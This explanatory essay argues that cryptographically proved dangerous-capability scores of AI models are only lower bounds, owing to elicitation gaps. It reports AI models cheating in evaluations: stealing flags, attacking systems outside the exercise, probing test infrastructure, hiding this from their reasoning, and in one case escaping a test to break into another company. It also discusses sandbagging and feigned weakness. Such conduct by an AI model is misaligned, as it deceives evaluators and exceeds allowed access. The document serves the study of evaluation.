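# Why a proved dangerous-capability score is only a lower bound

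## Proved evaluations and elicitation

A proved score is an AI model's test result, published with a cryptographic proof that a particular model obtained it under a particular procedure. A large language model's general design is often public, but the developer usually keeps secret its weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) set by training. Proved scores are meant for such confidential models. Outsiders who cannot see the weights would otherwise have to trust the developer's test results, but the proof lets them check that the model obtained the reported result under the stated procedure.

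Regulators are most concerned with dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a set of network-attack exercises. The developer allows at most two million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and publishes a success rate of 5% with a proof attached. A regulator whose rules start to apply at a 20% success rate must decide how to interpret that result.

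The regulator can be confident that the developer did not invent the score. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with fifty million. Both figures can be true of the same weights, so even a flawless proof of the 5% score does not rule out the 30% score.

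### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short public value that fixes a hidden object, such as a file of weights, so that nobody can later swap it for another. Developers usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. The developer publishes the string and keeps the file private. Outsiders can't learn anything useful about billions of weights from the string. A short object, such as a one-line prompt, needs random padding before it is hashed, because an outsider could otherwise hash likely guesses and look for a match.

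A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement is that the weights behind a given commitment produce given answers to given questions. To prove it, the developer writes the model's computation as a circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for operations that are hard to express that way. The developer then runs the model to fill in every intermediate value in the circuit, and commits to those values too.

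The verifier then spot-checks the encoding at random points. The encoding turns a long list of values into a low-degree polynomial, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A single false entry therefore shows up at almost any point the verifier picks. Checking takes far less work than running the model again.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving language models' test results and defines the properties such proofs must have. Completeness means that a developer with a true claim can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a developer with a false claim has only a negligible chance of doing so, whether it tries other weights, a different architecture or a made-up score. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security, which puts forgery far beyond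 any existing computer. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing more about the weights or the intermediate values.

Soundness prevents a developer from understating a score as well as exaggerating it, so a run that scored 30% cannot be reported as 5%. But the developer can still choose which run to conduct.

### From a test run to an attested score

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats proving test results as a separate branch from proving training runs or single answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) presented the first general design for proving test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. zkSNARKs are zero-knowledge proofs that are short, quick to check and require no back-and-forth between the parties. Earlier researchers had mentioned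 the application in passing or built it for one type of model, such as image-recognition networks. South and colleagues built a toolchain for any model that can be expressed in a common file format.

The developer first exports the trained model to that format, and the software translates each operation into part of the circuit. The software also converts decimals to whole numbers on a fixed scale, a rounding step called quantization. This can shift the model's outputs by a few percent, but the developer can check the effect on the score before generating any proof. The setup produces a proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. It also relies on public random parameters generated from secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many contributors therefore generate the parameters together, and the system stays secure as long as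 at least one of them deletes their share of the secret.

The circuit also computes H(W), the hash of the weights W. This hash is the commitment, and every later proof includes it.

The developer then runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and records the answers. For each question, it produces a proof that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) gives the recorded answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so a long reply needs a proof for every token, although the developer can compute these in parallel once the text exists. South and colleagues demonstrated this step on a sample of programming problems with nanoGPT, a miniature language model with about 250,000 weights. The method was too expensive to use on the leading models of the time.

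The developer now has a pile of proofs and needs one score. The simplest course is to publish the whole pile and let readers do the counting, but that reveals every answer. A competitor could train a copycat model on them, and in a test of network attacks the answers might include working attack code. South and colleagues therefore also describe a second circuit. It checks all the individual proofs, confirms that H(W) is the same throughout, compares each answer with the correct one and outputs only the total. The developer publishes three things:

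(Π, H(W), s)

Here Π is the combined proof and s is the score, such as the share of correct answers. Each scoring method needs its own circuit. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the circuit only compares one token with another. For programming problems, the proof must also show that the model's code ran correctly and what it returned, which South and colleagues describe as much harder. A network-attack exercise, in which a model issues hundreds of commands to a simulated network, would be harder still.

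The last step is to check the model that customers use. A developer could test one model and serve another, which South and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits only during tests. A user who receives a suspicious answer can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the published hash produce that answer from that question. A successful proof shows that the developer holds weights that could have given the answer, but not that it used them at the time. Many challenges on varied inputs make this difference unimportant in practice.

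South and colleagues were concerned with developers who exaggerate their models' performance. Their example of a false claim is a perfect score on an image-recognition test, and they warn that a developer could train a model to excel on the chosen benchmark and then honestly prove the score. A developer being tested for dangerous capabilities usually has the opposite incentive, since a low score may spare it costly safeguards. Liang and colleagues partly address the problem by having the developer commit to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences. The developer then can't adapt the model to particular questions, whether to raise or lower its score, but it can still train for or against the whole topic if it knows the topic in advance.

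*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a benchmark's problems while keeping the answers private. A model's provider submits a proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. The tasks are satisfying logical formulas and computing discrete logarithms, a type of number problem that much of cryptography relies on. Both suit this design because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

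In P4Bench, the provider proves that an answer is right, whereas in the scheme of South and colleagues it proves that a committed model gave the answer. This difference hardly matters when every provider wants a high score, but it matters when a provider wants to look weak. In P4Bench, such a provider could withhold its answers, and the missing proofs would not show that its model was unable to answer. South and colleagues' scheme can support a low score because it can certify wrong answers as readily as right ones.

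### What a language-model test has to fix

An image classifier's score depends almost entirely on the weights and the test images, but a language model's score depends on much more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends that testers record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. Although the guidance is about record-keeping, it is also a good starting point for a list of commitments, because a developer can vary anything not on that list without invalidating the proof. Tests in which a model acts over many steps need a few more entries.

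| Item to commit to | What it covers | What a developer could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself, after quantization | Test a weaker model |
| Prompts | Instructions, worked examples, formatting | Use wording that confuses the model |
| Scaffold | The program around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps | Give it no way to recover from an error |
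| Tools | Command line, internet access, specialist software | Leave out the one that the task needs |
| Token budget | The limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt | Stop the run before the model succeeds |
| Sampling rule | How the model picks each token, the source of randomness, the number of attempts | Repeat the test and publish the unluckiest run |
| Tasks | The full set of exercises | Drop those that the model solves |
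| Grading | The rule that turns attempts into a score | Mark partial or oddly formatted successes as failures |

Some of these are hard to specify exactly. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so the sampling rule has to include the random numbers. It is safer if the auditor supplies them after the developer has committed to everything else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary with the randomness turned off, for example because of how a provider batches requests. A circuit with exact arithmetic has no such variation, but then the proof is about a quantized copy that may differ slightly from the model customers use.

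If a second language model grades the answers, its weights and instructions also belong on the list. So do any safeguards that make the tested model refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses to attack a network will fail the exercise however capable it is.

Other researchers have extended the commitments beyond the weights. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes a way to test models on secret questions, in which the benchmark's owner would commit to the question set and later prove that the evaluation used it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) covers the model, the test code and the data, but uses hardware instead of a zero-knowledge proof. An isolated, encrypted compartment of a processor runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of all three to the result. This is much faster than generating a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone must trust the hardware's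 maker.

Regulators do not yet have a settled standard for which items to demand. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Elicitation

Committing to a prompt or a token budget stops the developer from changing it afterwards, but doesn't ensure that it was a good choice. Testers use the term "elicitation" for everything they do to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task, including prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) says that without this work, testers may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of the same model.

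Prompting is the elicitation method that needs the fewest resources. Schnabl and colleagues gave a small Llama model a general-knowledge test with no worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 58.9%. They compare this with a published score of 66.7% for Llama with five examples, and attribute the difference to prompting.

Scaffolding lets a model test and correct its answers. Without a scaffold, a model asked to break into a practice server writes out one plan, and a mistake in one command ends the attempt. A scaffold runs the command, shows the model the error message and lets it try again.

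Extra compute lets the model work for longer, or make several attempts and keep the best. In the UK AISI example, only the token budget differed between the 5% result and the 30% result.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights for a particular purpose. A tester might train a general model on several hundred solved intrusion exercises before giving it new ones. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on that text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning also affects the proof, because the new weights have a new hash that the old commitment does not cover.

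Sources differ on what counts as elicitation. The techniques that UK AISI lists all leave the model's weights unchanged. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy that includes fine-tuning and bases the amount of effort on the resources of expected attackers. The wider meaning seems right for dangerous capabilities, because someone who steals a model's weights can train them further.

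Elicitation also does not always aim for the maximum score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks only for a level of elicitation that suits the test's purpose, and a company choosing a customer-service model may reasonably care about typical performance. A developer could commit to every item in the table, follow a protocol that is sensible for ordinary use, and still prove a score far below what a determined attacker would get.

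South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound, even though its experiments gave models larger token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer. The experiments used a single simple scaffold.

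## What the proof says, and why it gives only a lower bound

A proved score comes with a precise mathematical statement. Let h be the hash that the developer published for its weights, and let e₀ be the whole committed test procedure: prompts, scaffold, tools, token budget, sampling rule, tasks and grading. Let r be the random numbers used in the run and s the resulting score. The proof establishes that:

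There are weights W such that H(W) = h and Score(W, e₀, r) = s.

With e₀ and r fixed, the test run is a calculation with only one possible result, so a circuit can check it. South and colleagues describe their attestation as evidence that there is a model that produces the stated result when run on the test data.

This statement covers a single procedure and a single set of random numbers. A regulator worried about attackers would want a statement that no procedure within an attacker's resources brings the score above a given level. One run is enough to show that a score is possible, but ruling out a higher score requires accounting for every other procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet.

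### Attainable score and elicitation gap

Some notation makes the difference exact. A procedure's score varies with the random numbers, so let μ(e) be the average score that procedure e would get over all of them, with the weights held fixed. Let K be a limit on cost. The attainable score is then:

S*(K) = sup { μ(e) : e costs at most K }

Here "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of these average scores exceeds. If there is a best procedure, the supremum is its average score. The definition also works if there is no best procedure, only an endless series of slightly better ones. The supremum depends on the form of access as well as the cost, because someone who can only send prompts has fewer procedures available than someone who can retrain the weights.

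The elicitation gap is the attainable score minus the score from the elicitation the testers used, or S*(K) − μ(e₀). Testers can estimate μ(e₀) by running the test, but they can't calculate the gap without knowing S*(K), which is the number they are trying to find.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, credit the idea of an elicitation gap to UK AISI and to Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test advanced models. They argue that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Such descriptions are often missing. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they audited, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off. A proved score is better in this respect because the developer has to commit to its settings, but it still applies to only one configuration.

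### Deriving the lower bound

The argument from a proved score to a lower bound has four premises:

1. The proof is sound, so weights with the published hash really do score s under e₀ with the random numbers r.
2. Nobody picked the run for its result, so s is a fair sample of what e₀ achieves. Ordinary statistics then give a number L, somewhat below s, that μ(e₀) very probably reaches or exceeds.
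3. The procedure e₀ costs no more than K and uses only the stated form of access, so it belongs to the set over which the supremum is taken.
4. A point on the test reflects a real success at the task.

A supremum is at least as large as every number in its set. It follows that, with high confidence:

S*(K) ≥ μ(e₀) ≥ L

The inequality itself needs only the first three premises. The fourth is there so that the result means something outside the test.

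The attainable score can't fall as K grows or as people invent new procedures, because an attacker can still run the old procedure with the smaller budget. A larger budget does sometimes hurt a particular scaffold, for example when a model fills its notes with irrelevant material and loses track of the task, but the attacker doesn't have to use the extra budget. A proved lower bound therefore remains valid as long as the weights and tasks stay the same, whereas a better scaffold could disprove a claimed upper bound at any time.

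### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a developer draws 100 network-attack exercises at random from a large pool. Under procedure A, a short run with a simple scaffold, the model solves 12. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 6% to 20%. If the true rate were 6%, the model would solve 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 20%, the model would solve 12 or fewer about as rarely.

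Now another team tests the same weights on the same exercises with procedure B, which has better tools and a larger token budget. The model solves 31, and the interval is about 22% to 41%. The two intervals don't overlap, but neither team has made a mistake, because each estimated the success rate under its own procedure.

The interval for A covers only sampling error. A different draw of 100 exercises, or different random numbers, might have produced 9 successes or 16. The interval doesn't account for changes to the scaffold, and a bigger test wouldn't fix that. If the developer had used 10,000 exercises and the model had solved 1,200, the interval would shrink to roughly 11% to 13%, but procedure B would still solve about 31%. Anyone who read the narrower interval as a range for the model's ability would be more confident in a less accurate estimate.

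If both procedures fit within K, the first result puts a lower bound of 6% on the attainable score, and the second raises that bound to 22%. The elicitation gap for A is about 19 percentage points if B is the best procedure within K, but 38 if some untried procedure would solve half the exercises.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test with no harmful outputs provides. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful outputs under a fixed procedure, such as 1% and 0.5% of the time. If 138 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds shift by a factor of two towards the safer hypothesis, and if 458 prompts produce none, they shift by a factor of ten. Such results are therefore evidence about how the model behaves under that procedure.

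Kaur finds that when harmful outputs are rare, a test that finds none barely changes the odds that the model could produce one under *some* elicitation, however many prompts the test contains. A single reproduced success, from a method that gives false alarms 1% of the time, raises those odds by a factor of 100.

### Why capability needs a cost limit

The attainable score depends on the limit K. Without K, the question would simply be what the model can do at all, and the answer would be nearly useless. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite Transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The result concerns one specially constructed network and does not show that every trained model has the same property, but it does show how little we may learn about a model from knowing that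 some prompt works.

A cruder trick, which works on ordinary models, is for an expert to write a complete attack, paste it into the prompt and ask the model to copy it out. The run would use very few tokens and the model would contribute nothing. Similarly, an attacker with unlimited freedom to retrain could overwrite the weights with those of a better model. A sensible limit on the procedure therefore has to count the labour and expertise that go into designing it, as well as the computing it uses. The tester should also have to settle the procedure before drawing the tasks, so that nobody can put the answers in the prompt.

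*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This philosophical definition helps separate inability from refusal, but it doesn't specify how long the model may try or with what tools, so someone still has to decide both.

For dangerous capabilities, the natural way to choose K is to consider who might misuse the model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing such capabilities, defines them by how much a model could help an adversary who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. K then depends on the actor's money, skill and access, so one model has several attainable scores, perhaps a low one for an amateur with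 a few hundred dollars and a much higher one for an intelligence agency.

Testers can trace part of this curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting performance over a range of computing budgets, because a result at a single budget may be a "budget-censored" lower bound, meaning that the run stopped while the score was still climbing.

### When even the lower bound fails

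The lower bound can be wrong even if the proof is valid, because the cryptography guarantees only the first of the four premises. The other three can fail in several ways.

The simplest way to get a proved score that is too high is to run the test many times and publish only the highest result. For a single run, the lower end of a 95% interval lies above the true success rate at most 2.5% of the time. For the best of 20 runs, that chance rises to as much as 40%, even though every run could have a valid proof. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the test's random numbers and giving the developer only one set. A developer who wants a low score would publish the lowest result, which would make the lower bound weaker than necessary but still true.

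Repeated attempts are legitimate when they are part of the procedure. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and may lose little by trying ten times. The share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts is then a valid score, as long as the developer commits to the ten attempts beforehand and counts the resources they use.

Leaked tasks are harder to detect. A model that saw the tasks during training may remember the solutions, in which case its score is a lower bound only for those tasks, not for new ones. *FUSE* says a score can be read as capability only if there are records of where the tasks came from and reports on possible leaks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that training tasks may closely resemble the test even when nobody has leaked it. A commitment to the tasks shows only that nobody changed them after a certain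 date, and the model may have seen them before then.

Grading errors matter most when the true score is low. Suppose a model solves 4% of the exercises, and the grader wrongly accepts 8% of the failed attempts. The reported score will be about 12%, and about two-thirds of the apparent successes will be false. If the developer committed to this grader, the proof will certify the inflated score.

Finally, the model may cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the test software for the answer. In one exercise, which a configuration mistake had made impossible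 to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own infrastructure.

UK AISI staff read transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated their published results. They found that asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, and that the cheating often did not appear in the models' written reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof that reveals only the total score hides the transcripts that a reviewer would need for this check, and a grading circuit that only compares the submitted flag with the correct one would count a stolen flag as a success. The developer could address this by showing the transcripts to an auditor in confidence, along with a proof that they belong to the scored run.

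A model that cheats on a test may still be dangerous. CSIS describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test, broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score inflated this way is a poor measure of the set task, but the break-in is direct evidence that the models can attack networks.

### From a test score to harm

Even a sound lower bound on a test score is not a lower bound on harm. *FUSE* points out that harm also depends on where the model is deployed, what its users intend and whether a filter screens its outputs. A model could solve 31 of 100 exercises and cause no harm because nobody with bad intentions has access to it.

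The exercises are only stand-ins for real attacks, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how many steps lie between the two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The template begins with a specific scenario, such as a person with some technical background but no security expertise using the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks test tasks that resemble steps in the scenario and measures how well people of different skill levels do on them without the model. A score of 12% has practical meaning only when compared with those results. If novices with a search engine already solve 15% of the tasks, the model may add little, but if they solve none, it may add a lot.

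Benchmark errors can go in either direction. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that real tasks are messier and less clearly specified than test tasks, so a benchmark can overstate a model's ability. But models also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a crashed server or a website's check that visitors are human. A person working alongside the model could deal with such obstacles in a minute.

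### What buyers and regulators need

A company choosing accounting software may want to know whether a model solves 80% of a set of bookkeeping tasks, as its developer advertises. A lower bound is enough for this buyer. If the proof is valid and the tasks resemble the company's own, the company can use the developer's procedure and expect the model to solve about 80% of its tasks. If someone later finds a prompt that raises this to 90%, the company benefits.

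A regulator with a 20% danger threshold has the opposite problem. It needs to know that the attainable score, S*(K), is below 20%, but a proof only shows that S*(K) is at least the proved score. A proved score of 31% on the network-attack exercises would therefore show that S*(K) is over the threshold, subject to the failures described above. A proved score of 12% would leave open whether S*(K) is below 20%.

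The developer's incentives make this worse. A developer has a strong reason to search for good prompts and scaffolds when a high score wins customers, and this search narrows the elicitation gap. But if a high score brings restrictions, the developer has a reason to stop searching early. It can do this without sabotaging anything, by declining to fund another month of engineering work and committing to the procedure it already has.

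A developer can also lower the score through its choice of tasks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks on which a system does badly, and suggest that outsiders check the selection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same concern about developers who write their own safety arguments. Its reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, tools, memory and guardrails. Commitments to the items that make up e₀ would have settled this, but would not have shown that e₀ was a demanding test.

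### Can any evaluation set an upper bound?

This difficulty is much older than proved scores. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it. They say there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation is optimal. The model might succeed with better scaffolding, more fine-tuning or a new way of interacting with it.

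Their main example is a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, in which GPT-4 Turbo's first-attempt success rate rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers built a new scaffold. They also point out that models can learn from material in the prompt. A model with most of the skills an attack requires may pick up the missing one from a few examples, so it is hard to infer safety from failure at the separate parts.

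Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that such scores are only lower bounds, and supports this with an argument about the evaluator. Suppose a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, and some that the evaluator cannot. If it knows how the evaluator perceives things, it can ignore the extra distinctions and answer exactly as a weaker model would, and no behavioural test will expose it. By contrast, a model that cannot tell two inputs apart must give both the same answer, so an evaluator who sees the difference will notice. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

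This is a worst-case result. It assumes that the model can compute whatever pretence it needs, and it does not estimate how often real models pretend. Barnett and Thiergart's problem arises even with a fully cooperative model, because the model's scaffold may still be poor.

The best reply is that a regulator concerned with misuse doesn't need a ceiling over all possible procedures. It only needs one over the procedures that actual attackers will use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer might get it. The developer hires a red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, and makes sure that it is stronger than they are. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists they stand in for. If they fail to get a dangerous result, the lone terrorists will probably fail too. The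 developer repeats the exercise as new scaffolds and training methods appear, and leaves a safety margin for whatever the red team missed. In the notation above, the argument needs this premise:

S*(K) ≤ μ(e₁) + m

Here e₁ is the red team's best procedure, m is the margin, and K and the form of access are those of the expected attackers.

Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They write that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that they might have advantages such as access to fine-tuning or versions of the model without safety training. But they doubt that evaluators meet this standard now. Goemans and colleagues try to make the standard practical by matching the elicitation effort to the attacker. For the most demanding cases, they recommend repeatedly improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until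 the gains tail off and no failures with trivial causes remain.

There is also some reason to think strong elicitation usually works. The essay *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* proposes that existing training techniques will nearly always get a model to do a task it can do, provided that people can check whether it has succeeded and the model is not wildly superhuman. ("Sandbagging" means deliberate underperformance.) It is fairly easy to check whether a break-in succeeded, so the hypothesis would cover many network attacks.

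Kaur's calculations show how informative a good red team's failure would be. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. This is a large exception to the rule that failures provide little evidence. But someone has to know the 90% figure, presumably from trying the procedure on models already known to be dangerous, and the next model may respond to different methods.

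The margin is also a weak point, because without evidence about how much elicitation can add, it is little more than a guess. In the example with 100 tasks, procedure B added 19 points. A developer that used procedure A might have thought a margin of eight points generous, since 12% plus 8 points only just reaches the threshold.

Redwood Research acknowledges that no red team can match the entire machine-learning research community, so a one-time test doesn't set a lasting upper bound on the capabilities of a model whose weights are public. It also acknowledges that training on human demonstrations may fail to bring out abilities that depend on strategies no human would use. Researchers can test their methods on models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, where a model imitates a much weaker one unless the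 prompt contains a password. But this can only show that a method recovers abilities the researchers already knew about. Goemans and colleagues add that states may hold high-quality private data that evaluators cannot use, such as an unpublished database of software vulnerabilities. This weakens the evidence from the evaluators' own fine-tuning, because better training examples can produce better performance.

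Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that a low score on its own doesn't establish an upper bound on a model's capability. An upper bound on what weak attackers could get the model to do is more plausible when the weights are secure and a strong red team has tried hard to raise the score, but it still depends on a judgement about the people and resources available to the red team and the attackers. Current practice falls short of even this limited goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and notes that some developers have been unable to rule out dangerous biological, chemical or network-attack abilities in their own models.

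## How far prompts, tools and computing raise scores

Anyone who adds a safety margin to a proved score needs evidence of how far better elicitation can raise that score without changing the model's weights. Measured gains on a range of tests run from a fraction of a percentage point to 66 points or more. They depend on the task, the model, and how generous the first test was with prompts, tools and computing.

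### Two results from 2024

The largest well-known gain comes from Naptime, a scaffold for finding software flaws that Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's security research team. They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which models find and exploit flaws in programs. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 for buffer overflows, where a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and from 0.24 to 0.76 for more advanced memory errors. Barnett and Thiergart cite the part of the buffer overflow gain achieved on a single attempt, from 5% to 71%. Repeated attempts account for the rest.

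In the same year, METR found a much smaller effect. It ran GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering hard science questions. Its simplest agent could run commands and Python code. The most elaborate one could also browse the web and edit files, and at each step it drafted eight possible actions. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the most promising action. Success rose from 30% with the simplest agent to 38% with the most elaborate, with an error of about six points on each figure, and the difference was not statistically significant.

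If the two errors were independent, the data would fit any true gain from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once the developer has trained the model well for such work. Training that changed the weights had already taken GPT-4 from 5% to 30%. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Its choice of tasks may have exaggerated the differences between agents, but it also hadn't tried some obvious techniques.

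Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast. Naptime improved on a setup that failed almost every time at one narrow type of task, whereas METR started with an agent that already worked. A poor scaffold can easily hold a model back. Two open-source agents that METR tried did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent with the same model.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and its agents' scores had stopped rising by that point. Recent tests of network attacks have allowed a hundred times as many tokens.

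### Larger budgets for network attacks

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from private sets of network-attack tasks. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so UK AISI used a tool that condensed earlier work so the model could continue. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A single success beyond 10 million tokens was enough to count a task in that 8%, so the average success rate may have risen by less than 8 percentage points.

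Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If going from 10 to 50 million tokens adds some number of points, adding that many again requires raising the budget to 250 million. UK AISI's warning that a 5% score might become 30% was an illustration rather than a measurement. The budget in that example doubles about 4.6 times, so the score would have to rise five to six points per doubling.

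An attacker could easily afford such runs. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The evaluator pays more, because a reliable estimate takes many tasks with several attempts at each. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for attempts to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker watching costs would stop near the low point, so an evaluator who goes well past it is testing for an attacker who doesn't mind the extra cost.

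The March tests included too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and they covered only network attacks. UK AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. One range required a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, enough to take a model from an average of ten completed steps to about sixteen, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them.

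Newer models raised scores more than the tenfold budget did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps despite a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges.

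### Time horizons

Success rates are hard to compare between tests because a score depends on how many easy tasks the test contains. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually takes much less time than a person would.

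METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs the model on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

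Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the stricter 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b). For example, if the 50% horizon is eight hours and b is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) calculated 80% horizons for network-attack tasks at different token budgets. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A reader who saw only the lower estimates would badly underestimate which attacks the models could carry out.

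This is because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 network-attack tasks, UK AISI found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. The tokens needed grew roughly as t^a, where t is the time a human takes and a is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Tasks varied a lot around this trend.

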